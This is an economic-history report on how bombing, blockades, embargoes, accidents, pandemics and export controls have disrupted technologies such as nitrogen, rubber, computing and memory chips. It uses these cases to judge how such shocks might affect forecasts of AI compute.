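Cities that had lost the most grew fastest afterwards. In the simplest estimate, the typical city had fully recovered its population share by 1960. After allowing for growth before the war, the recovery was about three-quarters complete by 1960 and complete by 1965. Hiroshima and Nagasaki also returned to their earlier growth trends, even though the atomic bombs immediately killed about 21% and 8.5% of their inhabitants, according to the study's figures, which are undercounts. Government reconstruction money explains little of the recovery, since it contributed less than one percentage point of growth in the worst-hit cities between 1947 and 1960.

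Davis and Weinstein (2004), in *A Search for Multiple Equilibria in Urban Industrial Structure*, examined eight manufacturing industries in 114 cities and found no sign that a large enough loss could push a city into a lasting, lower position. Cities typically recovered their share of manufacturing and even the particular industries they had before. The study looked at industry because population might recover without it, since families return home for reasons that do not move factories.

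It is less clear why the bombed cities recovered. Davis and Weinstein emphasise advantages of location that bombs cannot remove, such as a harbour or a plain. *The Economic Dynamics of City Structure*, a later block-by-block study of Hiroshima, found that the destroyed centre was the main hub of economic activity again within five years. Measured characteristics of the location did not explain this recovery.

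These findings give some reason to expect damaged industries to return, but they concern shares, and a city can regain its old share of a national economy that is still far below its former path. They also concern places rather than technologies. Machine shops and textile mills could restart with equipment that many firms knew how to make, and most of their workers had survived.

Cities closed three-quarters of the gap in the 13 years from 1947 to 1960. If they did so at a steady proportional rate, half of any loss remained after about six and a half years. A five-year forecast made in 1947 would therefore have been more accurate if it assumed no recovery than if it assumed a complete one. Over the horizon of most AI forecasts, the same loss would look like a lasting drop, even though an economic historian can describe the bombing as a temporary dip.

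### Added demand and lost supply

War raises the output of a technology if it adds orders that factories can fill, and lowers it if it closes factories or cuts off their inputs. The same war can do both, as when Japan's capture of the main natural rubber supplies pushed the United States into making synthetic rubber. For AI chips, the equation with both causes gives a rough idea of how much each matters to price-performance. The table shows how much price-performance would improve in a single year if sales of computing power suddenly departed from their normal growth, assuming, as above, that sales normally grow 2.5-fold a year and price-performance improves by 49%.

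| Sales in the year | All progress from time | Half from each | All progress from experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, 2.5 times the last year | 49% | 49% | 49% |
| War orders, 4 times the last year | 49% | 59% | 70% |
| Half of the last year | 49% | 29% | 12% |
| None | 49% | 22% | 0% |

Even in the middle column, a year without production leaves price-performance only about six months behind its trend. Because no chips are made during that year, it would do far more damage to the quantity of AI compute than to the technology's underlying cost. Buyers may also pay well above cost during a shortage, which would lower price-performance until the shortage ended.

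The evidence is stronger for the war-order rows than for the lost-output rows. Data on many wartime products support the claim that more orders lower costs, and Ilzetzki's method gives reason to believe that the orders caused the improvement. The evidence on lost output comes mostly from cutbacks such as those at Ford and Boeing, where demand fell but the plants remained intact. After an attack or a blockade, a chip industry could also lose engineers and specialised machines, and the time trend could slow if research stopped. The table leaves out these effects, so its lost-output rows are closer to a best case.

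Under Wright's law, a temporary surge in orders should produce a lasting improvement in a technology's cost or performance, because the extra units permanently add to cumulative output. It should not change the long-run rate of improvement once orders return to normal. Whether lost supply leaves a lasting gap depends on what survives. Japan's bombed cities kept most of their people and were part of a national economy that was growing again, but they still took 15 to 20 years to recover.

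## What happened to technologies cut off by embargoes and blockades?

An embargo or a blockade usually leaves factories intact but cuts off something they need. The damage then depends mainly on how quickly a substitute can be found. Germany lost access to Chilean nitrate in 1914 and the United States lost access to Asian rubber in 1942, and each had a large domestic substitute two to three years later. South Korea replaced most of one Japanese chemical within months in 2019. Soviet computing stayed years behind the West under four decades of Western technology controls. The effect of the 1973 oil embargo on American electricity is harder to judge. Prices stopped falling at about that time, but the change people often blame on the embargo had begun earlier.

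### German nitrogen

Explosives and fertilisers both need fixed nitrogen, or nitrogen combined with other elements. Before the First World War, much of it came from sodium nitrate mines in Chile. *Bedeutung der Renaturierung*, a text from the Archdiocese of Vienna, puts German imports in 1913 at 800,000 tons, worth 120 million marks.

By the end of 1914 the Royal Navy had cut German manufacturers off from Chilean nitrate, which they used to make explosives. The army by then needed at least 12,000 tons of explosives a month, about 20 times peacetime output, and making them took 20,000 tons of nitrate in November alone. The chemist Fritz Haber believed that around 14,000 tons of nitrate were left, enough for three weeks.

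Germany could keep fighting without Chilean nitrate because its chemists had already developed a substitute. Haber had found how to make ammonia from hydrogen and the nitrogen in air, and the chemical company BASF had opened a plant at Oppau in 1913 to do this on an industrial scale. Wilhelm Ostwald had found how to turn ammonia into nitric acid, the main ingredient of most explosives. 1914-1918-online's *Nitrate Production in Latin America* credits the two methods together with ending the German arms industry's dependence on Chile. It also repeats the claim that a munitions shortage would otherwise have cost Germany the war by 1915, which is plausible given how small the stocks were. *Nitrogen* (1920), a survey in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, describes other ways of taking nitrogen from the air, including an electric-arc process and one that makes calcium cyanamide. Germany used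 these as well, and bought acid from arc plants in Norway.

Capacity took much longer to build. Oppau made 40 tons of ammonia a day in its first year (Borchers, *Zahlen, bitte! 180 million tons of ammonia thanks to the Haber-Bosch process*). That is about 12,000 tons of nitrogen a year, roughly a tenth of the nitrogen in Germany's 1913 nitrate imports. Capacity rose strongly only when BASF built a second works at Leuna in 1916 and 1917. Until then the army had priority for nitrogen, and German farmers went short of fertiliser.

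Chile never regained its German nitrate market after the war, and Haber's process now supplies the world with about 180 million tons of ammonia a year. The blockade sped up a technology that was already in production and would probably have displaced Chilean nitrate eventually.

### American rubber

When the Second World War began, more than 95% of the world's natural rubber came from areas within Japan's reach, according to the journal American Affairs. Each tank required a ton of rubber. By April 1942 Japan had cut off almost all of the American rubber supply.

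Officials had foreseen that rubber imports could be cut off. Conversable Economist's *When Rubber Was the Critical Imported Good* (2026) describes three ways to prepare: growing rubber at home, stockpiling it or making it synthetically. In 1930 Dwight Eisenhower, then a little-known army major, proposed subsidising guayule, a Mexican plant that yields latex. Congress did not fund the idea until 1942.

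Chemists already knew how to make Buna-S, a synthetic rubber suitable for tyres, from butadiene and styrene, but it cost 25 to 35 cents a pound while natural rubber cost 20 cents, according to Time's *The Die Is Cast*. Edward Stettinius, a defence official, asked for 100,000 tons as insurance. Jesse Jones, who ran the government's lending, thought this was too expensive. In May 1941 the government contracted for plants that could make only 40,000 tons a year.

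Before the United States entered the war, *Fortune* magazine forecast that mass production of synthetic rubber would take two years and cost $100 million to $200 million, and that the country was in no serious danger of a rubber famine, according to Time's *Synthetics for Tires*. The forecast was about right on timing. According to the Polymer Science Learning Center, output of the main synthetic type was 3,721 tons in 1942, 182,259 in 1943, 670,268 in 1944 and 756,042 in 1945. The cost estimate was far too low. American Affairs puts the cost of the 51 plants at about a third of the Manhattan Project's, which would be roughly $700 million, though the wartime programme may have been much larger than the one *Fortune*'s forecast assumed.

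*Fortune* was also wrong about the rubber famine. At the end of 1941 the United States had about 500,000 long tons of natural rubber in stock and another 100,000 at sea, against military and civilian needs of 700,000 a year. That was enough for about ten months, but the gap in supply was about two years. The Rubber Survey Committee, which President Roosevelt appointed to find a solution, recommended a national speed limit of 35 miles an hour and nationwide petrol rationing, mainly to save tyres. It wanted to limit the average car to 5,000 miles a year.

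Even with these limits, the margin in 1943 was thin. According to Time's *Toward a Triumph*, officials put essential needs at 609,000 long tons, against an opening stock of 443,000, expected imports of 54,000 and expected synthetic output of 254,000. That would leave 142,000 tons at the end of the year, less than three months' supply. Without the synthetic rubber, stocks would have run out in about October. *The U.S. Rubber Famine during World War II* concludes that the shortage still hurt American productivity and military strength.

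Natural rubber returned to the American market after Japan's defeat, but synthetic rubber kept a large share. The United States had spent several hundred million dollars on a synthetic rubber industry that it could have started building in 1940, and had endured years of tyre and petrol rationing.

### Japan's controls on chip chemicals

In July 2019 Japan tightened its controls on three chemicals that South Korean manufacturers bought from it. Hydrogen fluoride etches and cleans silicon wafers, photoresist is the light-sensitive coating used to print circuits, and fluorinated polyimide goes into flexible displays. Japanese exporters could still sell the chemicals, but needed a separate licence for each contract instead of one licence for many. The Japanese government cited lapses in South Korea's own export controls, while the press linked the move to a dispute over wartime forced labour.

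The first trade figures showed that Japan's exports of hydrogen fluoride to South Korea fell 83.7% by volume in a single month, to 479 tons (The Japan Times, 2019). In *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade*, Makioka and Zhang (2024) compared these exports with Japan's sales of other products and its sales to other countries. They estimated that the controls cut the value of hydrogen fluoride exports to South Korea by 96.8% in the first quarter, and exports were still far below normal in 2021.

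Exports of the other two chemicals hardly changed. For photoresist, the new rules covered only the kind used with EUV machines, which made up less than 1% of the trade category by quantity. Japan also restored three-year bulk licences for some photoresist sales that December.

South Korea quickly replaced the missing hydrogen fluoride. Its total imports of the chemical changed little because suppliers in Taiwan and the United States increased their sales. By January 2020 Soulbrain, a Korean company, was making the liquid form domestically, according to Asia Business Daily's *Japan Grants Additional Permission for Hydrogen Fluoride Exports*. The newspaper also reported that quarterly operating profit at Stella Chemifa, a Japanese producer, had fallen 88%. A year after the controls began, Asia Business Daily found no reports of major damage to Korean industry.

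Makioka and Zhang found some wider effects, but the evidence for them is weaker. South Korean imports of chipmaking equipment fell sharply in the third quarter of 2019, perhaps because firms feared they could not get the chemicals to run new machines and put off buying them. Such machines are expensive and arrive irregularly, so one bad quarter proves little. Chip exports also dipped at the end of 2019, but the world memory market was weak at the time, and its effect is hard to separate from that of Japan's export controls.

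Photoresist was much harder to replace. Japanese firms have decades of experience with it, and developing a new one can take up to two years, according to the Taipei Times (2019). Samsung found a source of EUV photoresist in Belgium, and the value of South Korea's photoresist imports from there rose more than tenfold in one quarter. But the Belgian supplier was a joint venture between a local research centre and JSR, a Japanese photoresist maker, so Samsung had avoided the licensing rules while still depending on Japanese know-how.

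The South Korean government put 248.5 billion won, about $200 million, into research on materials, parts and equipment. Japan's share of South Korea's hydrogen fluoride imports dropped from 32.2% to 7.7%, according to Asia Business Daily's *Resolving Supply Uncertainty of Photoresists with 70% Dependency Rate*. Its share of photoresist imports fell less, from 93.2% in 2018 to 77.4% a few years later, according to the same outlet's *Dependence on SoBuJang Decreased*. Japan lifted its export controls in March 2023, but Asia Business Daily reported that a year later Japanese chemical makers had still not won back their share of the South Korean market.

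### Soviet computing

From about 1950 until 1994, the United States and its allies restricted sales of strategic technology to communist countries through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. Computers were among the main targets. The Soviet Union spent three years trying to buy a weather-forecasting computer, the Cyber 76, an advanced American machine priced at $13 million, but Time reported that the US government blocked the sale. The controls also covered equipment and know-how for mass-producing integrated circuits, which would have been worth more to Soviet industry than any single computer.

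A CIA assessment projected that by 1975 the Soviet Union might make a computer suitable for economic data processing, if it could buy modern production equipment and know-how abroad. Even then, the computer would be a copy of one that American industry had mastered producing in 1964, eleven years earlier. The CIA's *The USSR Confronts the Information Revolution*, from the 1980s, reports that Western experts put Soviet information technology five to ten years behind, or more.

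These are rough judgements by an adversary, and they cover different products. Taken at face value, they suggest that the lag stayed about the same for more than a decade. Soviet computing would then have improved about as fast as American computing, but from a much lower level, so the damage would have been a level shift. The shift was large because computing improved so fast. At the 45% annual logarithmic rate Nordhaus found for computing after 1945, eleven years of progress is a factor of about 140.

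It is much less clear that CoCom caused the lag. CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) lists several internal causes. Factories put production quotas ahead of quality, managers gained little by taking risks on new products, and design institutes coordinated so poorly with factories that engineers sometimes had to redesign a product before anyone could make it. Soviet leaders also wanted an independent industry, so they kept their distance from the international one, while Western European firms learned from American companies by trading and competing with them. The controls blocked Western technology that might have made up for some of these weaknesses, but how many of the lost years they account for is unknown.

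### What made substitution fast or slow

The German and American programmes took only about two years, most of it spent on construction, because engineers already had a process that worked. Hydrogen fluoride took even less time because factories outside Japan were already making it. A known process can still go unused if it costs too much. Synthetic rubber cost 25% to 75% more than natural rubber, and no private American firm would pay that premium for insurance against a war.

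Stockpiles keep users supplied while replacement plants are built, and rationing makes them last longer. If users cut consumption by a share c, a stock worth S months of normal use lasts S/(1−c) months. The ten-month American rubber stockpile would have lasted about 14 months with a 30% cut, which still left a gap for the early synthetic plants to fill. Germany had almost no nitrogen stockpile and got through because it already had several small sources.

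Tacit knowledge, the know-how that engineers pass on by working together, is harder to replace than equipment. Hydrogen fluoride and photoresist allow a fairly clean comparison because the South Korean government supported substitutes for both at once. Japan's share of South Korea's hydrogen fluoride imports fell by about three-quarters, while its share of photoresist imports fell by only about a sixth. However, the controls restricted hydrogen fluoride much more, so Korean buyers also had more reason to replace it.

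Public money speeds up construction but cannot make up for missing know-how. The Soviet state could direct as many resources as it liked to computing, and the CIA considered its scientists excellent, but the state still struggled to turn designs into products that factories could make reliably.

Computers also kept improving while the Soviet Union copied them. A country that copies a computer gets one that was modern when the copying started, so even a successful programme can leave it years behind. Synthetic ammonia and rubber did not have this problem, because ammonia is the same substance whoever makes it and a tyre made from synthetic rubber only had to be good enough.

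Four cases are too few to show how much each of these factors matters, and nitrogen and rubber are famous partly because their substitutes worked. But leading-edge AI chips seem more like Soviet computers than like rubber. Their designs and manufacturing processes change every few years, and a handful of firms hold much of the know-how. Export controls therefore cover both the chips and the machines that make them.

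### Did the oil embargo end cheap electricity?

American electricity got cheaper for most of the twentieth century. Yearly figures in the US Energy Information Administration's *Average Retail Prices of Electricity, 1960-2011* suggest that this decline did not end when Arab oil producers imposed their embargo in late 1973, although analysts often date the change to then. S&P Global, for instance, describes prices as rising dramatically after the embargo. The table compares the real price with a forecast that extends the 3.7% annual fall of 1960 to 1969.

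| Year | Actual price (2005 cents per kilowatt-hour) | 1960s trend extended | Actual above trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 9.7 | 9.7 | – |
| 1969 | 6.9 | 6.9 | – |
| 1973 | 7.1 | 5.9 | 20% |
| 1974 | 8.2 | 5.7 | 44% |
| 1982 | 11.0 | 4.2 | 161% |

The price had been flat or rising slightly for four years when the embargo began. By 1973, the gap between the actual price and the old trend was already half as large, on a log scale, as it would be in 1974.

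In *Fifteen years later* (2013), the historian of technology Richard Hirsh argues that power plants had stopped improving. He calls this "technological stasis" and traces it to hardware problems and to the behaviour of utility managers, engineers and manufacturers. Utilities had always offset higher costs with better plants, but by the early 1970s, before the price of fuel jumped, they could no longer do so.

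*Forward into the Past* (Gordon, 1992) explains why power plants stopped becoming more efficient. Manufacturers had improved efficiency by raising the temperature and pressure of the steam and building ever larger units. Average thermal efficiency, the share of the fuel's energy that becomes electricity, levelled off at about 33% in the late 1950s. The best plants reached 40%, but going further required exotic steels, and hotter steam corroded the equipment much faster.

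Before the embargo, manufacturers were already relying more on larger generating units, and they designed each generation before they had experience with the previous one. Units above 600 megawatts were out of service up to five times as often as units of around 100 megawatts. In Gordon's data, new plants ran at 62% of capacity in their first full year in 1963–67 but at only 48% in 1968–72.

To test whether units stopped growing because expensive energy reduced demand, Gordon looked at the late 1940s, when utilities typically installed two small generating units in each new plant. They would have bought one large unit if manufacturers had offered it at a lower cost per unit of capacity, so technology probably limited size. Gordon also considered environmental rules secondary, because serious problems appeared in equipment from the early 1960s and the main clean-air law came in 1970.

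The oil embargo still affected the cost of coal power. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (McNerney, Farmer and Trancik, 2010) breaks that cost into its parts and shows that the total fell 90% from 1902 to 1970, with better thermal efficiency accounting for more than half of the drop. Fuel costs then rose 70% between 1970 and 1974. The price of coal made its largest jump on record in 1973–74, which a government study attributed to the embargo and to fears of a miners' strike.

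Fuel explains most of the increase in the cost of coal power from 1970 to 1974, but not the increase over a longer period. The cost rose 57% from 1970 to 2006, and more expensive plant construction accounts for 87.5% of that increase. Fuel was slightly cheaper in 2006 than in 1970. Pollution controls, longer construction times and smaller plants all raised building costs, but McNerney and colleagues could not determine how much each one added.

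In the terms used for AI compute, the rise in fuel prices was a long dip and the end of technical progress was a slope change. The two happened within a few years of each other, so a forecaster in 1975 could easily have expected cheap fuel to bring back the old trend. Fuel became cheaper in the 1980s, and the real price of electricity fell by about a quarter between 1985 and 1999, but it stayed above its 1969 level and never returned to the old trend. According to the publisher's summary of Hirsh's book on the industry, most utility managers did not recognise how serious the technical problem was and concentrated on financial and public relations problems.

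## What have accidents, disasters and the COVID-19 pandemic done to chip supply and prices?

Accidents and natural disasters have usually stopped chip production for days or months, whereas embargoes and blockades lasted for years. Price changes have not matched the damage well. Prices doubled after a fire that caused almost no loss of chips, and barely moved after some earthquakes. The pandemic shortage of 2020 to 2022 lasted much longer than these stoppages, but chipmakers sold more chips during it than ever before.

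### The resin fire of 1993

On 4 July 1993 an explosion shut a Sumitomo Chemical plant in Niihama, Japan, that made about 60% of the world's supply of an epoxy resin used in chip housings. Memory prices jumped within days. Tech Monitor reported that distributors were asking $65 to $72 for a one-megabyte module that had cost $33 early the previous week. *Slowing Moore's Law*, an essay on the fragility of chip production, quotes a dealer who put the average spot price, the price for immediate delivery, at $89 a megabyte, up from $39 four weeks earlier. Large computer makers bought mostly under long-term contracts, so an analyst expected the price swings to add only about $30 to the cost of each machine. Small firms, which had to buy on the spot market, faced an extra $100 to $150 per machine.

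Panic contributed more to this than lost output did. Other resin makers had been running well below capacity, and most users held one or two months' stock. By December Sumitomo was producing again, and the American chip industry's trade association said this would prevent the feared shortage, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Semiconductor Group Says Shortage of Chip Resins Averted*.

Memory nevertheless stayed scarce until the end of 1995. *Slowing Moore's Law* points to a plateau in memory prices from about 1993 to 1997 as a sign that the fire had lasting effects. Jim Handy, a memory analyst quoted in the same essay, says a shortage was already developing and the fire only brought it on faster. The chip market grew about 30% a year from 1993 to 1996, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan, as people bought personal computers to run Windows. That growth supports Handy's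 view. An analyst fitting a trend in 1995 would have found a break in July 1993 and could easily have blamed the fire for the effects of the computer boom.

### Earthquakes and power cuts

Even a brief stoppage at a chip factory ruins some of the wafers in process, and engineers must check and recalibrate the machines before restarting. *Slowing Moore's Law* describes a voltage dip of less than a tenth of a second at a Toshiba flash memory plant in December 2010. The plant took two days to return to full operation, and world flash output fell by about 7.5% that quarter. A 13-minute power cut in June 2019 led to the loss of about 16% of a quarter's world flash output.

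The earthquake that struck Taiwan on 21 September 1999 did comparatively little damage to chip production. TSMC had full power again on the fifth day and was at 90% of normal wafer output by the eighth, according to Semiconductor Digest. UMC announced in *Return to Production for 90% of Fab Equipment* (1999) that most of its machinery was running after six days. Analysts cited in Computerworld's *Taiwan quake endangers chip supply* estimated that Taiwan's factories would lose one and a half to two weeks of production.

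Taiwan then made about 10% of the world's chips by value, so two weeks of its production was about 0.4% of annual world output. TSMC now makes about 90% of leading-edge chips, and the same stoppage there would remove about 3.5% of a year's leading-edge output. With AI chip sales growing 2.5-fold a year, that loss equals about two weeks of growth. An earthquake would have to wreck buildings or machines to noticeably change a five-year forecast.

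How much a supply disruption raises prices depends on the state of the market. After an earthquake in April 2024, the research firm TrendForce estimated that Taiwan's producers had lost about 1% of the quarter's memory output, according to AnandTech's *Impact of Taiwanese Earthquake on DRAM Output to be Negligible in Q2*. Demand was already weak, and Evertiq's *Taiwan earthquake spares DRAM and foundry production* found that spot prices hardly rose.

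### The Thai floods of 2011

In October 2011 floods hit Thailand, which had about a quarter of the world's hard drive manufacturing capacity. World shipments fell 29% in the fourth quarter and the average price rose from $51 to $66, according to Evertiq's *HDD prices not to return to pre-flood levels until 2014* (2012). Production took about a year to recover. By then analysts expected 2012 shipments to exceed 2011's by 4.3%, according to SupplyChainBrain's *It's Taken a Full Year, But Hard-Disk Production Back to Full Strength* (2012).

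Prices took longer to recover. *Slowing Moore's Law* quotes the storage company Backblaze, whose cost per gigabyte did not return to its September 2011 low until September 2013. That cost had previously fallen every year, so it was still two years behind its earlier trend.

Backblaze's cost per gigabyte never caught up with its earlier trend. It fell 45% between January 2009 and January 2011 but only 26% between January 2015 and January 2017. Drive shipments dipped only temporarily after the flood, while cost per gigabyte seems to have jumped and then declined more slowly than before. The flood probably did not cause all of that. The two largest drive makers were absorbing big acquisitions at the time, and buyers were moving from desktop computers to tablets. With fewer competitors and a weaker market, progress might have slowed anyway.

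Analysts also expected the flood to lower memory prices further, because the shortage of drives would reduce sales of personal computers, according to AFP's *Thai floods expected to hit PC shipments into 2012* (2011). AI servers likewise need several components, so a shortage of one could leave the others in surplus.

### Ukrainian neon

Chipmakers use neon in the lasers that print many circuit patterns. Two Ukrainian companies, Ingas and Cryoin, supplied 45% to 54% of the world's chip-grade neon when Russia invaded in February 2022, according to TechCentral. Both stopped production within weeks.

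The earlier conflict in Ukraine had already disrupted neon supply on a smaller scale. *A PE Model of Neon Exports from Ukraine* (DeCarlo, Goodman and Riker, 2022) calculates that the volume of Ukraine's neon exports fell 35% between 2014 and 2015, while their average price rose 242%. Some chipmakers then found other suppliers, and Ukraine's share of the market fell from 70% to 50%.

They assume that chipmakers need a fixed amount of neon whatever it costs, so other suppliers must make up any shortfall from Ukraine. From the 2015 figures, they estimated that suppliers provide about 5% more neon when the price rises 10%. For 2022, they predicted that the price would rise 84% if Ukrainian exports fell by 35%, and 195% if they fell by 70%. Extending their formula to a complete loss of Ukrainian exports gives a price about four times as high.

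South Korean chipmakers at one point paid 20 times the earlier price, according to TheElec. They were stockpiling, and the model does not include panic buying. The price later fell from 30 million won to 5 million won per 47 litres as they turned to Chinese and domestic suppliers and cut production because of weak chip demand.

There is little sign that the loss of neon stopped chip factories. CSIS's *Russia's Invasion of Ukraine Impacts Gas Markets Critical to Chip Production* reports that several large Asian chipmakers said they had adequate supplies. Neon is such a small part of a chip's cost that even a 20-fold price increase hardly matters if chipmakers can still get the gas. Running out is the greater danger, because they need 3 to 18 months to approve a new source.

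### The pandemic shortage

COVID-19 closed some chip plants. In early 2020, China extended its New Year shutdown, and in mid-2021 outbreaks slowed plants in Malaysia, which packages and tests about an eighth of the world's chips. But the large chip factories in Taiwan and South Korea kept running, and worldwide chip sales rose about 7% in 2020 and 26% in 2021.

The pandemic chip shortage came mainly from a swing in demand. Carmakers cancelled chip orders in the spring of 2020, when they expected sales to collapse. People working and studying at home bought laptops, and chipmakers gave the freed capacity to electronics firms. When car sales recovered later that year, carmakers had to wait behind those firms' orders. By early 2022 buyers were waiting about half a year for a typical chip, roughly twice as long as before the shortage. Many ordered more than they needed, which made the wait longer.

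Accidents made the chip shortage worse, but the losses from them were comparatively small. *Understanding Interactions Between Chip Architecture and Uncertainties in Semiconductor Supply and Demand* (2023) lists losses from a Texas winter storm that froze Samsung and NXP plants, fires at Renesas and Asahi Kasei, and a power cut at TSMC. These total about $0.7 billion, compared with $60 billion for the shortage caused by the surge in demand. The comparison is loose because the larger figure probably includes lost car sales, and a fire at a car-chip plant also costs carmakers far more than it costs the plant.

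Demand for graphics cards also surged. Nvidia launched its RTX 3080 in September 2020 at $699, and by the following spring resellers often charged more than twice that. Part of the reason was that people could earn the cryptocurrency Ethereum by running calculations on graphics cards, and its price had risen steeply. Nvidia responded in early 2021 by limiting the mining speed of some cards and selling separate chips to miners. Card prices fell in 2022 as cryptocurrencies crashed, and in September Ethereum stopped using mining. But supply was improving and gamers were spending less by then, so it is unclear from the timing how much of the markup miners had caused.

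Meanwhile, AI hardware kept improving. Nvidia kept to its two-year release cycle, launching its A100 data centre chip in May 2020 and the H100 in 2022. Its data centre revenue grew from about $3.0 billion in the fiscal year ending January 2020 to $10.6 billion two years later, though some of the increase came from a company it acquired in 2020. TSMC made the A100 and Samsung made the RTX 30 gaming cards, so the chip and the cards did not compete for production lines. Epoch AI's figure of fivefold annual growth in training compute since 2020 includes the shortage years.

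AI compute might have grown even faster without the shortage, but any slowdown was small compared with the normal growth rate.

### List price, market price and performance per dollar

Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, found that the cost of computing kept falling rapidly up to 2022, though more slowly since the mid-2010s. Their price data for ordinary processors come from around the time of each chip's release, and Del Sozzo and colleagues also used release prices for Nvidia's chips. Release prices do not show what buyers pay in a shortage, such as the higher prices for graphics cards in 2021.

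Suppose a new card is 1.7 times as fast as the one before it and has the same list price, but resellers charge double.

| | Old card, list price | New card, list price | New card, resale price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (old card = 100) | 100 | 170 | 170 |
| Price | $700 | $700 | $1,400 |
| Speed per $100 | 14.3 | 24.3 | 12.1 |

Performance per dollar has risen 70% at list prices but fallen 15% at the prices people pay. Chip performance itself is also up 70%. When the shortage ends, performance per dollar at market prices doubles without any engineering progress, so a forecaster who starts a trend line at the low point will overestimate the rate of improvement.

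List prices are useful for studying the technology, while market prices are useful for estimating how much compute a budget will buy this year. Both may be wrong for the largest AI companies. These companies buy under long-term contracts, as the big computer makers did in 1993, so their costs rise later and by less than spot prices.

Average selling prices also depend on which products people buy. If a shop sells 50 phones at $100 and 50 at $600, the average price is $350. If it then sells only 20 of the cheap phones and still sells 50 of the expensive ones, the average rises to $457, although neither phone costs more. Epoch AI's price-performance figure averages over the chips bought each quarter, so a change in the mix of chips can move it even if no chip's price changes.

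### The memory shortage of 2026

Memory became scarce again in late 2025, this time because of AI. *Global Memory Shortage Crisis* (2025), by the market research firm IDC, describes how Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron moved production from ordinary memory to the kinds that AI data centres use. Memory costs rose more than 300% in the year to August 2026, according to *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, 2026). Supply agreements and locked-in AI orders now take about half of available capacity, according to *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (Gangwar, 2026), an account of IDC's December forecast.

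| IDC's December 2026 forecast | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Smartphone shipments | −14% | −12.6% |
| Average smartphone price | +28.7% | +16.5% |
| PC shipments | −13.9% | −11.2% |

IDC doesn't expect relief until the second half of 2028. The average phone price is rising partly because makers are dropping their cheapest models. IDC expects shipments of phones priced under $200 to fall from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027. That shift can raise the average even if the prices of individual phones stay the same (GeekRadar, *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million*, 2026).

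IDC badly underestimated the chip shortage even after it began. Nabila Popal, an IDC analyst, told China Daily (2026) that "the tariffs and pandemic crisis seem a joke compared to this". In December 2025, the firm's pessimistic scenario had phone shipments falling 5.2% in 2026 and average prices rising 6% to 8%.

### Telling a demand squeeze from a supply cut

For phone makers, 2026 looks much like the aftermath of a factory fire, with memory expensive and hard to get. But IDC expected world output of DRAM, the main working memory in computers, to grow 16% that year, which is below the historical norm. IDC's 2025 analysis attributes the shortage to demand from AI data centres, then concludes that "supply constraints rather than demand growth" are making devices more expensive. Both descriptions are reasonable, the first for the memory industry as a whole and the second for phone makers.

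A simple model shows why price data cannot settle the matter. Let p and q be the changes in price and quantity, in logs. Buyers want q = d − e·p, where d is a jump in demand and e is how strongly they cut back when prices rise. Sellers offer q = z + s·p, where z is a change in capacity (negative after a fire) and s is how much extra they can produce at a higher price. Setting the two equal gives

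p = (d − z)/(e + s) and q = (s·d + e·z)/(e + s)

The price depends only on the gap between d and z. With e = 0.3 and s = 0.1, illustrative values for a market where neither buyers nor producers can adjust quickly, a demand jump of 0.2 and a capacity loss of 0.2 each raise the price by 65%. But the quantity sold rises 5% after the demand jump and falls 14% after the capacity loss.

Total output therefore distinguishes supply cuts from demand surges better than price does. Hard drive shipments fell 29% after the floods, which indicates a supply cut, whereas memory output in 2026 was on course to grow. Panic buying makes the distinction harder, because news of a supply loss set off a jump in demand in 1993 and again, for neon, in 2022.

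A supply cut leaves fewer components for everyone. In the 2026 squeeze, by contrast, AI companies are outbidding phone and PC makers, and IDC expects new capacity to go to AI and servers first. AI companies' compute can therefore keep growing as memory prices climb, though each dollar buys less compute than it otherwise would.

### A far deadlier pandemic

The World Health Organization estimates that COVID-19 caused about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, roughly 0.2% of the world's population. Most of those who died were past working age. Chip plants kept running largely because their staff were willing to come to work. A disease that killed several per cent of working-age adults could keep many people at home even where governments let factories open.

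A severe pandemic could also hit every supplier at once. Rival firms had spare resin in 1993, and Chinese producers replaced much of Ukraine's neon, but in a severe pandemic alternative suppliers might be short of staff too. Suppose ten steps of the supply chain each have only one source, and each source has a 90% chance of operating in a given month. If the failures are independent, all ten would operate in only about 35% of months. Stockpiles would cover short gaps but not a year of repeated waves.

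Deaths among specialists would do more lasting harm than plant closures. Past floods and fires didn't kill the people who knew how to run the plants, and South Korea's struggle to replace Japanese photoresist shows how slowly some of that knowledge spreads. Chipmakers also depend on equipment manufacturers' engineers, who often have to travel to install or repair machines. A pandemic that killed many specialists could slow the design of new chips as well as the production of existing ones, reducing long-term growth instead of causing only a temporary drop.

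Demand for AI could rise sharply if companies were short of workers, or fall if a deep recession left them unable to pay for it. Installed chips would keep working only as long as power stations and data centres had enough staff.

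## What have export controls done to AI compute, in China and worldwide?

Export controls mostly change who can buy chips, rather than how many exist. American controls have had no visible effect on the world's total AI compute, which has grown quickly since they began in October 2022. In China, they have blocked most legal purchases of the best chips and of the machines that make them. Chinese firms have smuggled, rented or built part of what they could not buy, and China's AI compute has also grown fast. Nobody knows how much faster it would have grown without the controls, partly because the AI boom began less than two months after the first rules, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

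### Four years of rules and reversals

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes the controls.

| Date | US measure |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS requires licences to sell China the fastest AI chips and many chipmaking tools |
| October 2023 | BIS extends the limits to chips that Nvidia had redesigned to comply |
| December 2024 | BIS adds high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking tools |
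| January 2025 | BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme, but says in May that it will not enforce it |
| April 2025 | The government stops sales of the H20, Nvidia's main chip for China |
| July 2025 | The government says H20 sales can resume |
| December 2025 | President Trump approves sales of the much faster H200, for a 25% fee |
| January 2026 | BIS begins to consider H200 licences case by case |
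| November 2026 | BIS restricts the renting of chips abroad to Chinese companies |

Morrison Foerster's legal guide to the November rule, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), describes the controls as expanding "in fits and starts". The H20 ban lasted only three months (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) criticises the mixed signals of January 2026, when the government reopened H200 sales while members of Congress were pushing to restrict Chinese access to rented chips.

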